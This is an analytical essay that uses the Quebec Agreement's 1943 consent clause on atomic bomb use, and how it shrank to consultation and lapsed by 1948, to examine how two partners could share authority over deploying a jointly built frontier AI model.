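# Consent and consultation over use: the Quebec Agreement and shared authority to deploy a jointly built frontier AI system

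## Using a bomb and deploying an AI system: the terms of the comparison

The Quebec Agreement was a secret pact, made in August 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent", according to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement*. A text of November 1945 referred only to "prior consultation", according to the encyclopedia entry *Quebec Agreement*, and by January 1948 the commitment was gone. Partners who build a frontier AI system together face similar questions. Could they share authority over its use, and would that rule survive if one of them had the machines on its own soil? A frontier AI system here means a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time, with the software that runs it.

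### Consent, consultation and notification

Suppose two countries, Arden and Brill, jointly fund and staff a project to build an AI model. The model runs in a data centre in Arden, which makes Arden the host partner, meaning the partner that physically controls the plants, weapons, data centres or model. Arden wants to open the model to the public on 1 June. Brill's testers think it is too good at breaking into computer networks and want three more months.

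Under a consent clause, neither partner may use or release the shared product unless the other agrees. If Brill refuses or doesn't answer, Arden may not release it.

A consultation clause obliges Arden to ask for Brill's views before deploying the model, but leaves the decision to Arden. Brill can delay deployment for as long as the consultation takes, and may change Arden's mind. But if Arden consults Brill in May and still prefers to deploy on 1 June, it can.

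Notification is weaker still, because Arden only has to tell Brill what it is about to do. Brill can warn its banks and hospitals to patch their software, and it can complain, but it cannot stop Arden, and Arden does not have to listen.

Even a consent clause gives Brill less than it may seem to. It lets Brill refuse a release, but not require one that Arden opposes. The clause treats both parties equally on paper, but if Brill has no copy of the model, it gives up nothing by promising not to release without Arden's agreement, and the whole bargain rests on Arden's promise. The right to refuse also doesn't give Brill the power to prevent a release. If Arden goes ahead anyway, Brill has a grievance, and whether it has anything more depends on what each party holds.

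### What there is to hold

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model makes fewer mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, this takes large amounts of data, specialised staff and compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run a model). The first and most compute-intensive phase of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

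Compute is the easiest thing for one partner to keep to itself, because data centres stand on somebody's territory and whoever controls the site can lock the gate or cut the power. Some developers train on their own chips, but others rent from specialised providers, so the host partner may itself depend on a provider.

Weights, by contrast, are a file. One partner has sole possession of them only until someone copies them, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. If Arden and Brill each keep a full set and each have a data centre, either can deploy without the other, and the clause has to restrain two host partners instead of one.

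Data is also easy to copy, but the training data isn't needed to run the model once training is over. Nobody possesses staff in quite this sense. Brill can recall its engineers, and their know-how will go with them, but the weights will remain where they are.

So timing works against the partner that doesn't host. By the time anyone has to decide about release, Brill has spent its money, supplied its data and finished most of its engineering work. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from refinement after the main training run and from extra compute at the time of use. This partly offsets the disadvantage, because a partner has more to withhold from a model that needs a steady supply of both than from one that is finished after a single run.

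The product also includes the software that developers wrap around the weights, such as filters that block dangerous requests, access to the web, and tools that let the model plan and act on a computer. Brill might agree to the model with its filters on but object strongly to the same weights without them, so Brill would have to specify a configuration as well as a model when it consents.

### The stages of deployment

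Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and its stages differ greatly in who gets access and whether anyone can undo them.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal use of an AI system as making it available "exclusively for the developing organization". Employees use the model to write code, run experiments and generate data, and some of that work goes into building the next model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that its model Claude was "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Amodei also put the AI-generated share of the company's internal code at about 90%. Nuclear weapons offer no good parallel, because a stored bomb does no work.

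In a limited release, the developer gives only chosen customers access. Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model this way in April 2026, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article from Attack Surface AI, reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on launch day.

Public release usually means anyone can send the model questions through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay in the data centre. The host partner can still change the model, restrict it or switch it off.

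Handing over the weights is different in kind. The developer may give them to a single recipient or post them for anyone to download. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), an essay that weighs the nuclear comparison against two others, contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread "cheaply once weights are released". Nobody can recall a downloaded file, so an objection from Brill the next morning would come too late.

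A model need not pass through all of these stages. Stix and colleagues expected in 2025 that companies would reserve a growing number of their most capable systems for internal use, possibly for as long as the systems are in use. They describe a commercial incentive. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a company that automates their work can use its lead to extend that lead, and it may prefer not to show rivals what it has.

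That forecast has held up well. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", apparently stronger than its best public model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not mean to release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that by November Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use only.

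### What an outside partner can see

The public stages are easy to watch because users complain, researchers run tests, journalists write about the product, and competitors analyze it. Internal use gets none of this scrutiny, and information about it comes out when the company chooses to release it. Kwon and Casper write that governments and the public cannot reliably determine which systems a company is running internally, what those systems can do, or whether staff follow the stated safety rules.

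The 2026 evidence fits that description well. The public knows about Model 2 because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report, and Mills relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Disclosures and leaks like these are good evidence that strong internal models exist, but much weaker evidence of how the companies use them. A partner would need evidence of use to know whether the other had kept its word.

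The law helps a little, since California's and New York's frontier AI statutes both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it. But as Kwon and Casper read the statutes, regulators receive the summaries without the underlying test data and have no independent way to check them, and neither statute defines "extensively", a word on which some of the duties depend. The timing of safety tests is another weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a set of safety assessments of AI companies, recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after".

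Brill's position would differ somewhat from a regulator's. It would see a good deal if its engineers worked in the data centre, but if it had only paid, it would know about as much as the press reported.

This affects how a consent clause should be worded. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. If the clause covered only release, Arden could run the model in-house for years without Brill's consent, using it to write Arden's code and train its successor. Arden might never need to release the model, so Brill might never be able to use its veto.

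### Where the bomb and the model part ways

Dropping a bomb is a single act, done on someone's order on a particular date, and the world hears about it. It is therefore mostly clear what a rule about "use" covers, though a government can also use a bomb by threatening to drop it, and it is far from clear that a rule on use against third parties covers threats. Deploying an AI system often involves no such moment. As Kwon and Casper point out, companies have little reason to give internal systems version numbers or release dates, so staff keep adjusting them and connecting them to other systems with no natural checkpoint. If Brill consents to a model on Monday, that is little evidence that Brill would consent to the version running on Friday.

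Somebody must then decide which changes need fresh consent. Under the European Union's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, a material change in a model's capabilities triggers a new assessment, but the developer decides what counts as material. If Arden and Brill borrowed that arrangement, the host partner would decide which changes the other could veto.

Copying makes the difficulty worse. A guard counting bombs would notice one missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Part of a model's ability can even be copied without the weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that gained much of a stronger model's skill in mathematics and coding through fine-tuning that reportedly cost about $10,000. A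 partner allowed only to ask the system questions might therefore be able to copy some of its valuable abilities.

A company that holds back a finished model also loses revenue every week and may lose ground to rivals, whereas a government loses no sales by leaving a bomb in storage. The host partner would therefore lose money each time the other partner vetoed use of an AI model, which would give the host a standing reason to want the clause removed. Sharing revenue would change this somewhat, since Brill would then lose revenue from its own refusals and would probably refuse less often.

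The AI case is easier in one respect, because a deployment can be stopped after it begins. A veto over a bomb is useless after the explosion, but Arden can take a public model offline in an afternoon, as long as the weights have not left its control. An objection that arrives a week late may therefore still achieve something, which makes mere consultation more useful than it would be over a bomb.

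### Is the nuclear comparison any use?

Many people doubt that AI is comparable to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the usual objections to the comparison. One is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy. Another is that AI is software, which is hard to detect and verify. Critics also object that private firms lead AI development, whereas states controlled the bomb from early on, and that there is no agreement about the dangers of AI like the one that followed Hiroshima.

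A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities, because AI development spans tens of firms and countries and its spread is therefore far harder to limit. The article accepts that the nuclear analogy offers "some lessons", but it recommends looking first to attempts to control cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, and working on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock development down.

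This is a strong argument against copying the rules that keep bombs from spreading to new countries. It is weaker against a consent clause, which only binds partners over something they have built themselves. Diffusion matters less directly here. If a rival firm will publish a comparable model next month, Brill's veto delays the use of such a model by only a month.

The objection that AI is software is stronger, for the reasons already given about copying and concealment. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. Nuclear history supplies a vocabulary, widens the range of arrangements that people are willing to discuss, and offers warnings. On this view, even finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. For shared authority over use, the warnings seem most valuable. Britain and the United States were wartime allies making a rule about the visible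 use of weapons they could count. If consent failed there because one side held the plants, partners in an AI project should expect worse, though they can conclude much less if it failed for reasons peculiar to the 1940s.

One case cannot settle which it was. Hatz passes on a caution from two of the scholars under review, Zaidi and Dafoe, that early nuclear history is a sample of one. Bombers, missiles, jointly built aircraft and contracts between companies enlarge the sample, provided that each case answers the same four questions:

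1. What act does the clause cover? It might be a launch, an export, a public release or any use at all. Whatever falls outside the wording, the host partner may do alone.
2. Who holds the thing? This means the weapon, the plant, the data centre or the weights, and also whether a second copy exists.
3. What can the other partner withhold? Raw material, bases, spare parts, money, chips and skilled people have all served as leverage at one time or another, but only something the host still needs on the day of the decision counts.
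4. What happened when somebody tested the clause? A partner that agreed to everything never found out whether it could refuse.

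## The Quebec Agreement's consent clause and its one use, 1943–1945

### How Britain lost its lead

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in the science of the bomb. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that a bomb would need between 1 and 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, where everyone else had assumed tons. The Maud Committee, a group of scientists, took up the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb might be ready by the end of 1943. By September Prime Minister Winston Churchill and his chiefs of staff had agreed to go ahead. Brown notes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that this made Britain the first state to decide to build an atomic bomb.

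In October President Franklin Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. Churchill took until December to answer, and the two programmes stayed separate. Brown blames British confidence in the science and an imperial outlook that hid the economic facts. Lord Cherwell, the physicist who advised Churchill, also had a more considered reason for keeping the work at home rather than letting another country be the host partner. He had warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much he trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy".

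Britain could not afford to host the bomb project itself. After Pearl Harbor the American programme had far more money than anyone had expected a year earlier, and British scientists who visited in 1942 were astonished by its pace. In July Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, code-named Tube Alloys, told Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should trade it for a merger while it still could. By then Roosevelt's chief science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had already concluded that they no longer needed British help, and in October they persuaded the President to go on alone. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, reasoned that the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work" and should share no more than it had to.

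In December 1942 Roosevelt agreed to give Britain only the information it could use during the war. The Americans stopped sharing information about heavy water production, electromagnetic separation, plutonium chemistry and the design of the bomb. The British retaliated by keeping their scientists at home. This slowed some of the American work, but the Americans then cut off all information, and Britain could not hold out for long.

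British officials estimated what it would take to build a bomb independently. A plant producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium a day would cost up to £3 million in research and up to £50 million to build. A plutonium reactor would cost £5 million, take up to five years and have to be built in Canada. Its heavy water would cost up to £10 million more, and its uranium metal £1.5 million. The project would require 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and 500,000 kilowatts of electricity, and it would probably come too late for the war in Europe. The officials unanimously advised approaching the Americans again first.

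The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* includes five messages about atomic cooperation that Churchill sent to Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's closest aide, between 16 February and 1 April 1943. In May Roosevelt told Churchill that the project should be a joint one, but he did not tell Bush, and nothing changed. On 20 July he wrote to Bush ordering a full exchange of information with the British. Bush was in London and did not see the letter for ten days. When he and Stimson met Churchill at Downing Street on 22 July, nobody in the room knew that Roosevelt had settled the question. Churchill assured them that Britain had no interest in the commercial uses of atomic energy. Roosevelt had already granted what Churchill wanted in return, but the assurance may still have helped, because American officials suspected that the industrialists in the British project were after a profitable post-war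 business.

### What each side promised

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The preamble sets out their reasoning. Building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste war resources, "and therefore a far greater expense has fallen upon the United States". Five articles follow in the text that Atomic Archive reproduces:

1. Neither country will ever use the bomb against the other.
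2. Neither will use it against third parties without the other's consent.
3. Neither will give third parties any information about it except by mutual consent.
4. Because the United States carries the burden of production, the President will specify the terms on which Britain shares in any post-war industrial or commercial advantages. The Prime Minister disclaims any interest beyond what the President considers fair, just and good for the economic welfare of the world.
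5. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington will oversee the project. Its members and their immediate technical advisers will exchange everything, and scientists will exchange fully with others working on the same part of the research. For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the exchange will depend on ad hoc arrangements that the committee approves.

British scientists rejoined the project, and Britain gained seats on the committee and a veto over use. The United States gained the scientists' help, the freedom to set post-war commercial terms, and a matching veto, although Britain had no bomb to use. Churchill thought this was the best deal available, and he accepted the restrictions to get the knowledge Britain would need for its own weapons after the war. But the exchange of information was weakest on the large plants that made the United States the host partner, so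 British scientists could learn much more about how a bomb worked than about how to run the plants needed to make one.

The rule on use is one line long. Roosevelt and Churchill did not define "use" or say who would give consent, in what form, or how quickly. They also did not say what silence would mean or set an end date for the promise. Any dispute over interpretation would go to the committee, where the Americans held three of the six seats, and there was no procedure for breaking a tie.

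The rule on information was just as short, and the Americans enforced it. In 1944 they discovered that Britain had secretly promised the physicist Hans von Halban to share nuclear information with France after the war, in return for free use of French reactor patents. The United States and Canada objected that this broke the agreement, and Britain gave way and broke its word to the French. Britain was relying on American heavy water for a reactor in Canada and on American goodwill for nearly everything else, so the stronger partner's veto held without a confrontation. Under the consent rule on use, by contrast, the dependent partner held the veto that mattered.

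### The committee in Washington

Stimson chaired the Combined Policy Committee, though he learned he would do so only on the morning of its first meeting, on 8 September 1943. The other American members were Bush and Conant. Field Marshal Sir John Dill and Colonel J. J. Llewellin represented Britain, and C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, represented Canada, which had not signed the agreement but had contributed to the work. Anderson had won the committee as a concession in the final negotiations. It met only eight times in two years. A technical subcommittee did much of the business and could act without consulting the full committee when its members were unanimous.

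A party of British scientists reached America on the day the agreement was signed, expecting to begin work. American officials did not learn what it said for another two weeks, and the scientists went home. The two sides then argued until December about the rules for exchanging information. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, found the wording loose enough to continue keeping each part of the work sealed off from the others.

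The committee's listed functions were to agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle questions about the agreement, but not to choose targets. According to Ehrman's *Grand Strategy* (1956), the British official history, a separate group in Washington, responsible to Stimson alone, planned the bombing of Japan from November 1944, and the committee as a body knew nothing of the plans. Some of its members knew a good deal privately, but Britain would register its consent in a committee that did not discuss what Britain was consenting to. A joint AI board that met every few months and never saw the deployment plans would have the same weakness.

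### A promise hidden from Congress

The consent rule was the only part of the agreement that troubled Stimson. The President had signed without asking Congress, which would never have accepted a foreign veto over an American weapon. The agreement took effect the day he signed it. By 4 September 1943, Soviet intelligence had the details from a spy in Britain. The relevant congressional committee first learned of them in an oral summary on 12 May 1947. Britain published the text only in 1954, according to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

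Secrecy made the clause possible but also fragile. Congress could pass a law that conflicted with the agreement without knowing the agreement existed, as it did in 1946 with the McMahon Act. Britain could not publicly protest a breach of a secret agreement, so the Americans would have faced few consequences. The agreement also depended heavily on Roosevelt himself. After he died in April 1945, Churchill's atomic advisers made discreet inquiries in Washington and were dismayed to find that it did not bind the new president, as Ruane writes in *Winston Churchill, the atomic bomb and the end of the war*.

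In September 1944 Churchill visited Roosevelt at his home in Hyde Park, New York, where the two initialled a second secret paper, an aide-mémoire briefly recording what they had agreed. Once a bomb was ready, the two countries might perhaps use it on Japan "after mature consideration", and they should warn the Japanese that more bombs would follow until they surrendered. Collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", which in effect required both countries' consent to end the partnership. The leaders also rejected any move towards international control of the bomb.

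Roosevelt kept this paper from almost all of his government. Brown says he never disclosed it to any member, but Admiral William Leahy, his chief of staff, had handled a copy and kept a muddled memory of it. When the British cited the aide-mémoire in the Combined Policy Committee in June 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, and Stimson had to ask London for a photograph. A special section of the Air Ministry made one and a trusted officer flew it to Germany, according to Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Groves continued to doubt that the paper was genuine. Many years later the American copy turned up among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Somebody had apparently filed it there thinking that Tube Alloys had to do with naval guns or boiler tubes.

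### Sixty-five days in 1945

On 23 March 1945 James Chadwick, the senior British scientist in America, told Anderson that an atomic bomb would almost certainly be ready in the late summer. On 30 April Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, who had replaced Dill on the committee, reported that the Americans proposed to drop one in August.

In the message that Ehrman reproduces, Wilson asked whether Britain agreed that the weapon should be used against the Japanese. If Britain disagreed, Churchill would presumably have to take the matter up with the President. Even if it agreed, there were still points to discuss, such as whether to warn the Japanese first. Wilson gathered that the American chiefs of staff would oppose a warning.

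Anderson replied on 2 May that Wilson should remind General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, of the Quebec Agreement, and say that he needed Churchill's instructions on the American plans and on how the two countries should consult about them. Anderson wrote to Churchill the same day. Germany surrendered within the week, and Churchill did not answer until 21 May. He agreed, but thought it better not to insist for now on "any legalistic interpretation of the Quebec Agreement". Anderson immediately drafted a telegram to Wilson and sent it to Churchill, who approved it on 18 June.

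Sixty-five days passed between Wilson's message and the committee's minute, and for 47 of them the matter was waiting for Churchill. On 1 June, while Anderson's draft was still unread, the American Interim Committee, a body set up to advise on atomic policy, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, on a war plant surrounded by houses, with no warning of what kind of weapon it was. Wilson had raised the question of a warning a month earlier, but he received permission to discuss it only after the Interim Committee had given its advice.

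Stimson and Marshall were out of Washington when the telegram arrived, but Wilson learned that they intended to ask the British how best to record their concurrence. A minute of the Combined Policy Committee seemed most suitable. Wilson asked for final confirmation on 28 June, and Anderson submitted a paper the next day. Churchill initialled it on 1 July, though Ruane gives the date as 2 July.

The committee met at the Pentagon at 9:30 a.m. on 4 July. Wilson announced that the British government concurred, and added that Churchill might want to discuss the matter with President Harry Truman at their coming meeting in Germany. According to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), the committee then "took note" that the two governments had agreed that the weapons "should be used by the United States against Japan". It did not debate the question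 or vote on it. It then turned to what the two governments should disclose about the weapon, including how much Truman should tell Stalin.

The minute specifies no target, date, number of bombs or condition about warning. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, reads it as blanket consent that covered Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any other city the Americans might have chosen. In the case of Arden and Brill, this would be like Brill giving a single approval that covered every later version of the model and any customer.

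### Veto or formality?

British officials knew about the operation. The group planning the bombing included William Penney, a British scientist and the only person on either side who had already studied the choice of targets. He and Groves kept Wilson informed, and Wilson wrote privately to Anderson. By the spring the planners had a list of about ten Japanese cities with Hiroshima at the top. They expected the factories to produce one uranium bomb and two plutonium bombs a month. Ruane says that the Americans chose the first target unilaterally. This is fair at the level of governments, because no British minister had a say, although Penney gave technical advice.

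Britain knew much less about the reasons for using the bomb. It apparently consented without hearing the arguments for use or seeing the Interim Committee's recommendations, and it does not seem to have known that the Committee was considering the question. It also consented before the Americans had made up their minds. Ehrman calls this a "blank cheque".

Nobody in London seems to have seriously considered refusing consent. Wilson's message came closest, but he treated refusal as a remote possibility. Several of the few people who knew about the bomb had doubts about how the Americans meant to use it. Anderson was deeply concerned. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving the Japanese 48 hours' warning. Cherwell had told Churchill in March that Britain could not intervene in the American debate, but he was convinced, wrongly, that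 the Americans would propose a way to avoid an arms race before they used the weapon.

These doubts never became British policy, because Churchill kept the subject to himself. When Anderson asked him in 1944 to brief the War Cabinet and the chiefs of staff, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister days before Hiroshima, said later that he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb. In practice, Churchill alone held the British veto, and he had no wish to use it.

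Historians disagree about why Britain consented. Ehrman thinks British ministers were being realistic, because the Pacific was an American theatre, the project was overwhelmingly American, and the British had learned that they did best when they acknowledged the limits of their contribution. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of British atomic energy, similarly wrote that ministers did not see the use of the bomb as a problem on which they had to form a view, and that they hoped being agreeable would help extend the partnership into peacetime. Other historians have argued that Churchill wanted the bomb used, or at least welcomed its use, as a way to put pressure on the Soviet Union.

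Hymans rejects both accounts. In his view, Ehrman and Gowing mistake Churchill's choice for a national judgement. During 1944 Anderson, Halifax and Cherwell pressed for early talks about international control, which might also have limited how the Allies used the bomb, but Churchill blocked them every time. They arranged for the physicist Niels Bohr to put the case to him, and Churchill would hardly listen. Hymans also rejects the explanation that Churchill wanted to frighten the Soviet Union, because a man who saw the bomb as a winning weapon would not have left the papers on his desk for weeks. He concludes that Churchill still thought of the bomb as a bigger explosive until 22 July, when he read the full report of the first test.

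The evidence on the 1944 debate is strong. The delays are weaker evidence than Hymans suggests, since the end of the war in Europe and a general election could have held up almost any government business. But Hymans also quotes a May 1944 letter in which Churchill told Cherwell, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us." Someone who believed that would have seen little point in insisting on a veto.

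The historians are much closer on whether the veto would have worked. Hymans finds it hard to imagine Britain stopping a determined American government, and argues only that an earlier diplomatic effort might have influenced it. Ehrman writes that the British could not, in the last resort, have enforced a legal reading of the agreement. Ruane describes the American request for consent as more a diplomatic courtesy than the acknowledgement of an obligation. This may slightly understate the request's importance, because Stimson and Marshall intended to have British concurrence on record before the bomb fell, which suggests that going without it would at least have been awkward. But they expected Britain to agree, and nobody can say what they would have done if it had refused.

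Britain also had very little left to withhold, because the plants, bombs, aircraft and crews were all American. In the same month, at the Potsdam conference, the British chiefs of staff accepted a consultation clause on general strategy for the rest of the Pacific war. That clause still let Britain keep its own troops out of an operation it disliked, as long as it gave notice. Britain's formal right over the bomb was much stronger, but it had no troops to hold back, and a refusal would have endangered the post-war partnership it hoped for.

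At Potsdam on 18 July, Churchill urged Truman to soften the demand for unconditional surrender and leave the Japanese some show of military honour. Truman replied that he did not think they had any left after Pearl Harbor. Churchill had nothing to bargain with by then, because the committee had recorded Britain's consent two weeks earlier.

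## How consent became consultation and then lapsed, 1945–1948

The 1943 consent clause, which gave Britain a veto, remained the only agreed rule on use until it lapsed in January 1948. Short histories usually say that the veto had already shrunk to a right to be consulted in November 1945, but that claim rests on a working paper that neither government adopted. The clause lasted another two years mostly because the two sides never finished the agreement that was supposed to replace it.

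### Three texts in two days

By the autumn of 1945 both governments wanted to replace the Quebec Agreement, which they had made to get a bomb built during the war. Attlee's government had decided to build atomic plants in Britain, for which it needed uranium and American know-how. In November Attlee went to Washington with Sir John Anderson, who now advised him. On a boat trip on the Potomac, they agreed with Truman and James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, to revise the Quebec Agreement.

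The visit produced three papers. On 15 November Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, issued a public declaration on international control. It proposed a United Nations commission that would work towards, among other things, eliminating atomic weapons from national armaments (Truman Library, 1945). The other two papers, dated 16 November, covered the partners' relations with each other.

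One short memorandum, signed by Truman, Attlee and King, made three points, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history. The signatories wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy". They agreed that the Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust, a joint body that bought up uranium, should continue. And they asked the committee to recommend arrangements. None of these points addressed who may use the bomb.

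The words "prior consultation" come from the other paper, a longer memorandum that Anderson and General Groves signed and addressed to the committee's chairman. That memorandum also provided for a narrower exchange of information.

| Text | Signed by | Use of the bomb | Exchange of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill | Not against third parties "without each other's consent" | Full on research, case by case on large plants |
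| Short memorandum, 16 November 1945 | Truman, Attlee and King | Nothing | Full and effective cooperation "in the field of atomic energy" |
| Groves–Anderson memorandum, 16 November 1945 | Groves and Anderson | "Prior consultation" | Full and effective cooperation "in the field of basic scientific research" |

The Groves–Anderson wording would have let an American president use the bomb despite a British refusal without breaking a promise. Anderson signed the new wording, apparently without resisting it. He had handled the telegrams giving Britain's consent in July, so he may have known that the veto gave Britain little power.

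### A replacement that never arrived

The Combined Policy Committee took up both memoranda on 4 December 1945. According to the U.S. State Department's published minutes, Robert Patterson, the new Secretary of War, said there had not been time during Attlee's visit to prepare a formal replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Groves and Anderson had therefore worked out heads of agreement "in the nature of a preliminary working paper". Lord Halifax, for Britain, took their paper as general guidance on how to carry out the short memorandum. Patterson stressed that it would completely supersede the Quebec Agreement, including the article on commercial uses, and Groves added that it was not exhaustive.

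The committee then told a sub-committee of Groves, Roger Makins of the British Embassy and a Canadian to draft an executive agreement, which an American president can make without Senate approval. So at the end of 1945 the consultation clause was still an item in the paper from which the sub-committee was to draft that agreement.

The American draft was generous. It provided for full and effective cooperation in exchanging the information each country needed for its own atomic programme. Separate letters between the President and the Prime Minister would have freed Britain from the wartime restrictions on commercial use. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of the papers from 1946, places a sub-committee draft just before the full committee's meeting of 15 February.

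While the committee was considering the draft, its American members raised a legal difficulty. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register new international agreements with the UN, which publishes them. The Americans asked whether they would have to register this one, and how publishing it would affect the UN talks on international control. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans now doubted that they should help build such plants in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

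To avoid having to report a new agreement, the British proposed in April 1946 that the three governments record their conclusions in the committee's minutes until the UN talks were over. The American members, with Canadian support, replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation set at Quebec, so it would have to be reported too. On 15 April the committee gave up and handed the matter back to the governments.

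Article 102, which was meant to discourage secret treaties, applies only to agreements made after the Charter came into force in October 1945. The Quebec Agreement was older and could stay secret, but on the American reading its replacement could not. The article therefore helped keep the Quebec Agreement's secret veto in force.

Consultation almost certainly never replaced consent in law. The words "prior consultation" appear only in a proposal signed by a general and an adviser, and the agreement it was meant to lead to was never made. American officials were still trying to remove the consent clause in November 1947, which suggests they did not think it had lapsed two years earlier. Churchill told the House of Commons on 13 April 1954 that the Quebec Agreement "was annulled on 7th of January, 1948" (Hansard, 1954). It is unclear how far the agreement ever bound Truman in law, since no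 legislature had approved it, but the consent rule had as much force at the end of 1947 as it had in 1945.

A half-finished renegotiation can therefore leave the imaginary partners Arden and Brill with two versions of the rule. Arden's officials might come to believe that they only have to consult Brill, while Brill's lawyers still have a signed promise that Arden won't deploy without Brill's consent. Nobody would find out which version counted until Arden wanted to deploy something. Britain and the United States avoided this problem only because they had no occasion to use the bomb.

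### What Attlee complained about

Some accounts have the British finding mere consultation insufficient. They did find something insufficient in 1946, but it was the supply of technical information.

The committee's deadlock set off a long exchange of telegrams. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it solve its own problems faster. He also complained that the Americans cooperated readily over raw materials, where they gained, but much less readily where Britain would benefit for the moment. Truman replied on 20 April that he had not understood the short memorandum to oblige the United States to supply designs for a plutonium plant or help build and run one, and that nobody had told him this was the intention. He took "full and effective cooperation" to cover only basic scientific information.

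In a memoir printed by a New Zealand newspaper (Papers Past, *Control of Atomic Weapons*), Truman recalled that, until the United Nations had effective control, the British wanted the Americans either to make atomic weapons available to Britain or to supply the data it needed to start producing its own. Attlee's government would have less need of a say over American bombs if it had its own.

In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, Acheson (1946) reported that Attlee had urged Mackenzie King, the Canadian prime minister, to take a strong line on what the earlier memorandum meant, and that King had declined. The Canadian Embassy instead sent a letter saying that Canada's own conduct showed how King understood the agreement, since the Americans had full information about the Canadian plant at Chalk River and an official permanently stationed there. Acheson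 took the letter as a way to avoid interpreting the agreement.

Attlee tried again by letter in June, after the Senate had passed a bill that would make the argument pointless. The archive's summary of *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files (2023)* describes a letter, evidently this one, in which he reviewed the wartime agreements and rejected the idea that the partnership should now dissolve. He wanted a full exchange of information with proper security precautions.

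Arneson was writing specifically about sharing information, so his silence about the use of the bomb proves little by itself. But Truman's recollection and the June letter support the same conclusion, and the British could hardly have been disappointed by a consultation clause that was never in force. In 1946 Attlee's government probably cared a great deal about learning to build plants and rather little about its veto.

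### The McMahon Act

Truman signed the bill Attlee feared, named the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, on 1 August 1946, and it took effect at the start of 1947. The act created a category of "restricted data" that American officials could not share with any foreign country, including allies. British scientists still in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

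Congress, which still knew nothing of Roosevelt's promises, was legislating during a spy scandal. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected with evidence that led to the conviction of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project in Montreal. The case made it hard for American officials to argue for telling the British more.

With the Act, Congress unknowingly ended the technical cooperation that Britain valued in the agreement. The Act did not affect the consent clause, which Britain had barely used, because a president can ask a foreign government for its agreement without sharing restricted data. In January 1947 the British government, resentful and cut off, decided to make its own atomic bomb.

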